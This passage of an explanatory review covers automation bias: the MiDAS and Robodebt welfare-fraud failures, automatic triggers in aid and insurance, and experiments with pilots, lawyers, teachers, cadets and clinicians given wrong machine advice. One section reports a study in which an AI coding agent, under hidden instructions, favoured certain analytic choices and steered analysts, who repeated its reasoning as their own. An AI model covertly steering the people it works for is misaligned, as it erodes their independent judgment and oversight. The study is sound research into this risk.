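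Administrative judges were throwing out findings by April 2014. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a republished *Detroit Free Press* investigation, quotes rulings in which judges blamed missing data. In one, the judge said MiDAS could not read documents scanned into a separate filing system, so it had never taken a claimant's faxed form into account. But each ruling settled only one case, and the rules stayed in place for more than a year.

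The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The U.S. Department of Labor then told the agency that an automated system may not make such findings. In January 2017, a federal judge halted collection until staff had reviewed each case, and the governor signed a ban on fraud findings made by computer alone (Associated Press, 2017).

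### What the state's own review found

The best-known figure about MiDAS, its 93 percent error rate, comes from a first batch of 22,427 findings made by computer alone, of which the agency overturned 20,965 and upheld 1,462, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* put the total number of flagged fraud cases at 53,633, so the error rate covered fewer than half of them.

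The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017). The agency had reviewed 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 made by computer alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then passed to an investigator. If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the reversal rate for the other computer-only findings was about 74 percent, so the early figure was not typical.

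The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they should not have had but had not intended fraud. The mismatches therefore often did indicate overpayment, and the mistake was to treat them as proof of fraud.

The comparison suggests that review helped, since 56 percent of findings survived with an investigator and 15 percent without one. Yet nearly 10,000 findings that an investigator had handled were still wrong or unsupported. An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain why. It covered 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding was based on averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor later disallowed. Reversals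 for all other reasons made up only 13 percent of the cases reviewed.

Most of these errors are therefore poor evidence of automation bias. An investigator who followed the agency's method and spread a quarter's wages over 13 weeks repeated the program's mistake, however carefully they read the file, so the two checks were not independent. The 15 percent of reversals in which the agency reached the claimant and learned something new are better candidates for automation bias, because some of those people could presumably have told an investigator the same thing by phone the first time.

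The gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure the effect of human review, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. If investigators received the cases with the strongest evidence, more of their findings would have survived regardless of how they reviewed them. It was also unclear which cases belonged in which group. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, but by August it counted 22,589 referred to an investigator. In Mendyk's case, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings. However, the log marked each step "batch", the label for an automatic change, and showed the steps seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

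The review left out 4,955 cases resolved on appeal, but this is less of a problem for the comparison. Even if investigators had handled all of those cases and judges had overturned every one, the reversal rate for investigators' cases would have risen only to 54 percent. The review also left out any claimants whom investigators cleared at the outset, because it covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. This omission matters more, since the figures may understate how much the investigators achieved.

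The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). In November 2026 the agency replaced its 14-year-old computer system. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that officials want to automate standard procedures so staff can focus more on complex claims.

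### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on it in July 2023. The welfare agency had long compared the income that people declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records. When the two differed, staff used to investigate, for instance by asking an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, staff no longer did most of that work, and recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, often years later. If they did not, or could not supply the details, the system spread their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt.

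Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the last 13, when they correctly declared no income. Because entitlement depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, the average is evidence of a debt only for people whose pay hardly varied.

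Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, reached the same conclusion in several cases. The agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme, much as Michigan's agency carried on after judges' rulings there. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case, and the Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging was invalid. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

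In a 2021 class action judgment, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.7 billion or more, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and promised refunds in 2020. In June 2026 a court approved Australia's largest class action settlement, which took the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that around 125,000 people would receive their compensation tax-free under planned legislation.

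Neither MiDAS nor Robodebt was an advanced predictive model, and their error rates are no guide to those of a modern one. Their failures are still relevant to modern models because most of the damage came after the systems had flagged someone. With a better model, fewer innocent people would have received questionnaires, but those who missed them would still have become debtors by default. Lawyers could find the averaging error by dividing a wage by 13. Errors in a learned model might have taken longer to expose, because few models are so easy to check.

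### Systems designed to act alone

Under forecast-based funding, donors agree beforehand to release aid when a forecast crosses a set threshold. In July 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund used it for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. A longer-range forecast triggered preparations on 4 July, and a shorter-range one triggered the distribution of aid a week later. The fund released about US$5.2 million, part of which paid for cash grants of roughly US$53 per household. Researchers who surveyed the area afterwards found that households that received the grant were 36 percent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood.

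That forecast was right, but planners expect others to be wrong. The Red Cross, which tried the approach in Uganda, sets the trigger for each measure according to how often it is willing to act "in vain". This applies the cost threshold from the previous section. Water containers handed out in advance are still useful if the flood never comes.

Parametric insurance pays when a measurement passes an agreed value, without anyone assessing the actual losses. Jamaica has US$150 million of this insurance through a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a hurricane's central air pressure falls low enough near the island. Hurricane Melissa met the condition in October 2025, and the bond paid in full. An independent agent checks the measurement, but nobody has discretion over the payment.

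Most documented failures of parametric insurance are missed payouts. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, although the storm did serious damage, because its air pressure had not dropped far enough. Malawi had drought insurance in 2016, when millions of its people needed food aid, but the insurer's model at first indicated no payout. The model was based on a slower-maturing maize than many farmers had planted. People noticed the discrepancy and corrected the model, and about US$8 million arrived in early 2017, months after the government had declared an emergency.

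Earthquake systems have the least time to act. On 11 March 2011, a seismometer on Japan's north-eastern coast detected the start of a magnitude 9 earthquake. The railway's system cut power to the bullet trains, which applied their emergency brakes before the strongest shaking reached them. No train carrying passengers derailed, though an empty test train did. In 2004, however, a bullet train derailed when an earthquake struck almost directly beneath it. Such systems also produce false alarms. In August 2016, electrical noise at one seismometer led the national weather agency to issue an alert for an enormous earthquake near Tokyo. The agency withdrew the alert seconds later, but some commuter trains stopped for a few minutes.

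| System | Cost of a false alarm | Who bears it | Time available | Who agreed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Debt and penalty, lost wages or refunds | Claimant | Months or years | The agency |
| Robodebt | Debt for past benefits | Recipient | Months or years | The government |
| Flood funding | Aid spent without a flood | Donors | Days | Donors and aid agencies |
| Catastrophe bond | Payout without a matching loss | Investors | Weeks | Investors and the insured government |
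| Train stop | A short delay | Passengers and operator | Seconds | The operator |

The cases differ most in how much time a person had to check. More than a year passed between Cahoo's questionnaire and the finding against her, so a phone call would not have caused a significant delay. A driver who took time to confirm an earthquake warning would lose most of its benefit.

How reversible an action is depends partly on how quickly someone finds the mistake. An agency can return wages and tax refunds, and both governments eventually returned a great deal of this money, but repayment does not undo every harm. MiDAS labelled Carmelita Colvin a fraudster in 2014, and a sheriff's office refused to hire her because of the charge and her debt to the state. A judge did not dismiss her case until 2020. The Royal Commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving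 Robodebt demands.

Unlike the bond's investors, who receive interest for taking the risk of a payout, the claimants in Michigan received no compensation for the risk of a false charge. The agency had a financial incentive to charge them. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the time of the first review, as Michigan Public reported, and legislators took $10 million of it to balance the state budget.

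Whether automatic action is justified depends more on who agreed to the rule than on whether it was set in advance, since the logic trees were also written in advance. The Jamaican government and the investors each accepted a rule that could cost them money. Train passengers did not negotiate theirs, but they lose only a few minutes to a false alarm. The humanitarian and insurance triggers also leave people free to act when the system does not. Donors, for example, can still send food after a drought that the insurer's model missed. A claimant with a default finding, however, had to get someone to reopen it.

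### What inquiries can show about causes

Inquiries are good at reconstructing a sequence of events. They can compel witnesses and obtain internal emails, which is how the public learned of the 2014 legal advice in Australia and of the warnings in Michigan. They can establish that nobody looked at a file, or that the person who did had no power to stop the process. They have more difficulty showing that a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. The investigators' 44 percent figure suggests that having a person review every MiDAS case would still have left thousands of errors as long as the averaging rule remained in place. Witnesses also have reasons to protect themselves. Undark found that nobody involved in building or approving MiDAS had accepted responsibility in the court documents then available.

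Governments hold inquiries after scandals, so the systems they examine are not representative of those in use. An automatic payment system that makes few mistakes, and corrects them when people complain, seldom prompts an inquiry. Wrongful accusations of fraud are also easier to see than missed fraud, because the accused can sue and talk to reporters, while no one sues over fraud that the software misses. The record therefore contains many commission errors and few omission errors, and it cannot show what share of automatic systems go wrong.

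## Laboratory and survey experiments outside medicine

An inquiry can establish that a reviewer accepted a wrong output, but not whether they would have decided correctly without it. Experimenters can test this directly because they control who receives an output and whether it is correct.

### How an experiment isolates the bias

Suppose researchers want to know whether risk scores lead screeners to investigate families they would otherwise leave alone. They write 20 case files, agree on the right answer for each and attach a risk score. Four of the scores are wrongly high, and each is contradicted by the caller's own account, which screeners can open with one click. Screeners get these four files wrong 40 percent of the time. The files may simply be hard, so a second group judges the same files without scores. If this group gets the four files wrong 15 percent of the time, the wrong scores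 account for the other 25 percentage points.

A mistake counts as automation bias only if the case file contains evidence against the tool's output. Researchers also have to plant the errors, because they often can't tell whether a real tool's output is wrong until much later, if ever.

Many experimenters replace the unaided group with people who receive the same advice from a human expert. This tests the narrower question of whether people defer to machines more than to other people. People who accept all advice uncritically would show a large effect when compared with an unaided group, but none when compared with a group advised by an expert. A needless investigation harms a family just as much if the person who ordered it would also have deferred to a human expert. But the difference affects the remedy, because if people defer to every adviser alike, an agency gains nothing by replacing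 its model with a human analyst.

### The simulated flights

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment comparing people with and without a computerised aid. They gave 80 students a simplified flying task that required staying on course while watching a set of gauges. Half of the students also had the aid, which reported events and gave instructions for responding to them. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. The aid was usually right, but on a few planned occasions it missed an event or gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges.

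Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 3 percent for students without it. The aided students also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Both groups could see the gauges, so neither a lack of information nor the difficulty of the task can explain the gap in missed events.

A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues had tested 25 airline pilots in a more realistic simulator. The pilots missed roughly half of the automation failures that triggered no alarm, such as a new altitude that the system had not loaded. A false message also reported an engine fire while the other engine indicators stayed normal. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although pilots said afterwards that such a message would not be enough by itself to justify doing so. About two-thirds remembered at least one confirming sign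 that the simulator had never shown.

This study had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many of the failures pilots would have missed anyway. The false memories are probably its most troubling result for designing confirmation steps, because a supervisor who must type a reason for approving a warning may sincerely cite evidence that is not in the file.

### Attention under competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains both complacency and automation bias largely in terms of attention. It draws partly on a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, in which participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes failed to correct a fault. Participants caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When they had only the engines to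 watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

On this account, people have limited attention and direct it to the tasks where neglect would do the most harm. Manual tasks go wrong at once if nobody attends to them, while the automated task usually runs correctly without supervision. The longer it runs without an apparent problem, the more sensible it seems to check it less often. People who check less often have fewer chances to see the system fail, so their trust can keep growing after it has started to make mistakes.

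Automation bias can occur without competing tasks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, cites an earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found the bias in people doing a single task. Lyell and Coiera tied the bias more closely to mental load than to the number of tasks, and above all to how hard the output was to verify. A child welfare screener with one long, contradictory file may therefore be as vulnerable as one handling four short files at once.

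In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, participants followed a wrong diagnosis after calling up the readings that contradicted it. Some of them seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in. This failure of attention fits neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias, and a reviewer who did the same would appear diligent in a log of opened files.

### A random risk score in a custody case

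In family law, unlike in flying, evidence is ambiguous and a decision takes longer than a few seconds. Trail (2024), in *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making*, tested what might happen if a risk score reached the courtroom, which Allegheny County's practice is meant to prevent. About 250 American lawyers, law students and judges with experience of child welfare or juvenile law took part online, of whom only 10 were judges.

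Participants read two cases and answered as if they were the judge. The cases involved possible neglect of Jonas, aged ten, and Carlos, aged five. Jonas's case included possible medical neglect. Both stories came from real Texas cases in which the parties had fought over removal. Participants rated on a six-point scale how likely they were to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home or leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly assigned low, medium or high score and answered the same questions again. The text described the model as 90 percent accurate.

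The table compares the second answers of people who saw a medium or high score with those of people who saw a low score, adjusting for their first answers. The differences appear to be in points on the six-point scale.

| Order | Jonas, medium score | Jonas, high score | Carlos, medium score | Carlos, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take into state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Place in a foster home | +0.17 (not significant) | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
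| Leave with mother | −0.31 | −0.88 | −0.31 | −0.78 |

A shift of less than a point could still change a judge's order when the judge is close to undecided. But participants' first answers predicted their second answers much better than the score did, and their confidence hardly changed.

Trail reads the medium-score results as a sign that putting any number on a moderate risk pushes lawyers towards removal. The comparison with the low score can't establish this, because the same differences would appear if the medium score had no effect and the low score reassured people. A group that answered twice without seeing a score would have helped distinguish these explanations. It would also have shown how much people change their answers just because they are asked again, particularly when the question begins by mentioning a "new" risk score.

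The experiment also does not measure automation bias in the strict sense, because neither case had a right answer and so nobody could be wrong to follow the score. Participants could also reasonably give some weight to a source that was supposedly 90 percent accurate. Real tools fall short of that. Trail puts Allegheny's tool at 70 to 80 percent on a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, on which guessing scores 50 percent.

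The result is still worrying because a score like Allegheny's does not address the legal question, yet it affected how the participants, most of them practising lawyers, answered that question. Trail nevertheless argues against hiding scores from courts, reasoning that a score that prompted a case is evidence in it and that lawyers have a duty to ask for it.

### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

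Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared an algorithm with a human expert in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew, with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, varied the teachers' names. Participants were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch, whether the score came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes.

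The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence, although people sometimes cite the effect as a finding about officials. The experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also have differed from the public all along, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

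If reviewers do adhere selectively, their review can introduce discrimination that the model lacks. The reviewer in the earlier arithmetic confirms 20 percent of false warnings when judging them independently. If this reviewer defers to the model on 80 percent of warnings about one ethnic group and 40 percent about another, they will confirm 84 percent of false warnings about the first group and 52 percent about the second. The agency would see this only if it broke down its acceptance rate by group and by whether the warnings were correct.

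The same mechanism can operate without ethnicity being involved. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Friso Selten and colleagues (2023), who found that Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, with no sign of automation bias. Recommendations that people follow only when they already agree do little to worsen or improve decisions.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) found that the source of advice matters for one kind of error. The researchers showed more than 1,300 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a deliberately wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The teachers could then revise it.

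Teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates whether or not they thought an AI had given them. They corrected harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them, and according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, this widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22 percent. The gap is based on the error that remains after a teacher revises a grade, so the 22 percent is a relative change in the size of that error and does not measure how many teachers left a harsh grade alone.

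Rigissa Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. If that carries over to risk scores, a supervisor would correct a wrongly high score less often than a wrongly low one, and innocent families would be harmed. Child protection is very different from marking, though, and a supervisor has other reasons to let a high score stand, including fear of blame if a child is hurt.

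Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology deferred most to harsh AI grades. An agency might easily choose reviewers with the same traits.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from an earlier survey and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by checking the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

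The analysis of errors covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed. With advice from an AI, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

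Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has no good reason to reject the advice. Adjusting for practice scores should account for some of this difference in skill, but each score is based on only five aircraft. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when AI tools were less familiar.

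The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group, as in the first Dutch experiment.

Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected correct advice in 45.1 percent of trials among the public and 44.4 percent among cadets, far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures are probably much too high. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject it roughly nine times in ten. The analysis counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would appear to have rejected good advice. The number of trials suggests that the count includes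 such cases, although the paper describes a narrower count. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about over-reliance than about algorithm aversion.

### Analysts whose agent had a hidden preference

The experiments so far involved a single piece of advice about a single question. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention achieves. The participants worked for about an hour with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as writing and running code, to assess an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative.

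The analysts had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, which include measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and weighting farms equally or by production. Both options were defensible in each decision. A coin flip determined which one the AI agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions were to stay honest, not to distort the data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

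Participants chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, so an option's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it. Even participants who had already taken a side often switched when the agent favoured the other side.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). With 50 participants, the true effect could be zero or quite large.

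The contrast may arise because the agent had already influenced how participants estimated what the programme achieved before they made their recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations from the agent's leanings alone, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common answer. A person can therefore make the final decision freely and still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier choices implied. But the researchers did not plan this test in advance, and they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes.

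This is not automation bias as defined here, since no option was wrong and no evidence contradicted the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open the possibility that participants found its arguments convincing. In a welfare office, the comparable risk would come from software that selects and summarises the evidence. A supervisor might weigh the summary carefully and never learn what it left out.

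When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent of participants repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, so poor memory does not explain this. A well-argued reason in an approval form is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer thought of it independently.

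### Which conditions recur

Kate Goddard and colleagues published an influential systematic review in 2012, when most decision aids still followed fixed rules. They concluded that workload, task complexity and time pressure increased reliance on automation, and that experience and confidence in one's own judgment reduced it. Romeo and Conti find a similar pattern in experiments from 2015 to 2025, with some complications.

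Workload and time pressure have the most consistent effects. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) in which participants first looked at a problem and then saw the AI's answer. Those who had less time for the final decision stayed closer to the AI's answer, while those who had more time to look at the problem beforehand trusted themselves more. The effect was weaker in spatial reasoning, where participants could work out the answer.

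In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Dashboards that heavily condensed the data led participants to check less, but their decisions were no worse. Allegheny's "high-risk protocol" label condenses the data even further.

The evidence on experience is harder to interpret, because knowing the job and knowing the technology have different effects. Romeo and Conti regard professional expertise as the most important protection, but they rely heavily on studies of clinicians. Outside medicine, Keding and Meissner (2021) gave AI advice to 150 senior executives making research investments. The advice improved their decisions, but they overestimated its reliability. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) examined knowledge of AI in the 9,000-person survey behind the West Point comparison. People who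 knew very little about AI tended to distrust its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew a lot were the best calibrated. The technologically confident Greek teachers may belong in the middle group.

First impressions of a system's reliability also last. Nourani and colleagues (2022) showed some participants a system's strengths first and others its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while the others made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In an experiment by Duan and colleagues (2024), people also carried trust from one AI system to the next, which they seldom did with human colleagues. A county's staff may therefore initially judge a new model by their experience with a different product.

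Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how strongly people react to errors they have seen. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration, this chance would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents while this value fell by 20, so participants adjusted only partly to the errors. Success also depended on participants' own instructions to the tool, which may partly explain why they bid below this value.

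### Error rates and stakes

Experimenters plant many errors so that they have enough to measure. In the worked example of 10,000 cases, the model misses 40 real cases among the 9,350 it does not flag, or about one in 234. A participant would have to read about 2,340 unflagged files to meet ten such misses, more than any laboratory session allows. But the 1993 engine experiment and Lyell and Coiera's review suggest that people check a consistently reliable system least. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate the rate of omission errors for a tool that is almost always right when it gives no warning.

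A high planted error rate can be realistic for warnings, since three-quarters of the warnings in the same example are false. The main difference between the experiment and real work is then feedback. The cadets learned within seconds whether they had identified each practice aircraft correctly. A supervisor who approves an investigation may wait months for the outcome, and may never learn whether a dismissed report was true.

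The stakes in these studies were also small. Trail's survey did not affect where any real child lived, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they might also make people follow the official score to protect themselves from blame, like the Canadian judges and lawyers who used tools they considered unreliable. One experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, by Sato and colleagues (2020), suggests that higher stakes increase trust. Participants in a simulated high-risk setting trusted an imperfect warning system more than other participants did, especially under a heavy workload, regardless of its reliability.

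An agency therefore can't assume that its own staff defer at the 41 percent rate from the student flights or the 18 percent rate from the aircraft task. It would have to estimate their rate from cases they believe to be real, for instance by inserting a few wrong scores and stopping any resulting action before it affected a family.

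## Experiments with clinicians given wrong model advice

Medicine has the most experiments on trained professionals, largely because researchers can often establish the right answer, for example by having a panel of specialists read an X-ray. They can't do this for a court's decision to remove a child from home, because nobody can establish how the child would have fared there. The main results range from 7 percent to 60 percentage points, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

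### Planted errors in medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that guides follow-up care. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

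| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got more than half of these images wrong. Readers also got faster as the session went on, which could mean they were learning the task or checking less.

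The gap of up to 60 points between the radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because it also includes the benefit of the right ones. The two effects can't be separated, since nobody read the mammograms without help. If the radiologists would have rated 60 percent correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15 to 40. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings.

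*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced ones stayed at 19. There were only three readers at each level, so the study is weak evidence that long experience gives complete protection, particularly given the mammogram results.

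In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured the harm against clinicians' unaided accuracy, with many more participants. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In two cases without AI, their accuracy was 73.0 percent. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia.

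The accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased predictions lowered it by 11.3. If both effects stayed the same in practice, the losses would cancel the gains once about one case in five came with a biased prediction. An agency therefore can't tell from its model's accuracy alone whether the model improves its staff's decisions.

Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of elderly patients. This should have alerted a careful reader to the problem. Yet accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw heatmaps, and the difference from the group without them was not statistically significant.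 The confidence interval for that difference runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps might have prevented almost two-thirds of the loss in accuracy or none of it.

### Wrong advice that comes with an argument

A language model can produce a written justification for its diagnosis, whereas a heatmap shows only where a model found its evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a test of the effect of such justifications, carried out in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half had access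 to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle connection. The planted advice was that she had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, based on an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that the physicians had never received. Any physician who followed this advice had contrary evidence in the file, so following it meets the strict definition of automation bias.

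Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Scores averaged 73.3 percent in the group given flawed advice and 84.9 percent in the group given accurate advice. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 percent of cases in the flawed-advice group, compared with 90.5 percent in the accurate-advice group.

The 11.6-point difference in reasoning scores understates the effect of following a bad recommendation, because it averages over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 23 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of physicians in each group did so. If the errors also affected only the physicians who consulted it, their loss in the flawed cases was closer to 33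 points.

Every physician in the trial had taken the AI training course, so the trial can't show whether such training works, although people sometimes cite it as proof that it doesn't. Flawed advice might have reduced untrained physicians' performance more. The trial also had no group without AI, so the physicians who received flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have on their own.

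*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) directly recorded whether clinicians accepted a language model's advice. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from the model. The advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 percent of the right ones.

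After each case, the participants learned whether the advice had been correct and gained or lost points, so they could have noticed that it was wrong more often than right. They reported about 0.8 points less trust in the wrong recommendations on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. If supervisors behave similarly, a survey showing that staff are sceptical of a risk score would be a poor guide to how often they accept a wrong one.

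The 50 percent figure probably does not apply to doctors making diagnoses. Most participants were nurses, who seldom diagnose patients. The study recruited from a paid online panel that did not check licences. Choudhury and colleagues also counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may be slightly higher.

### Physicians who could see the outcomes

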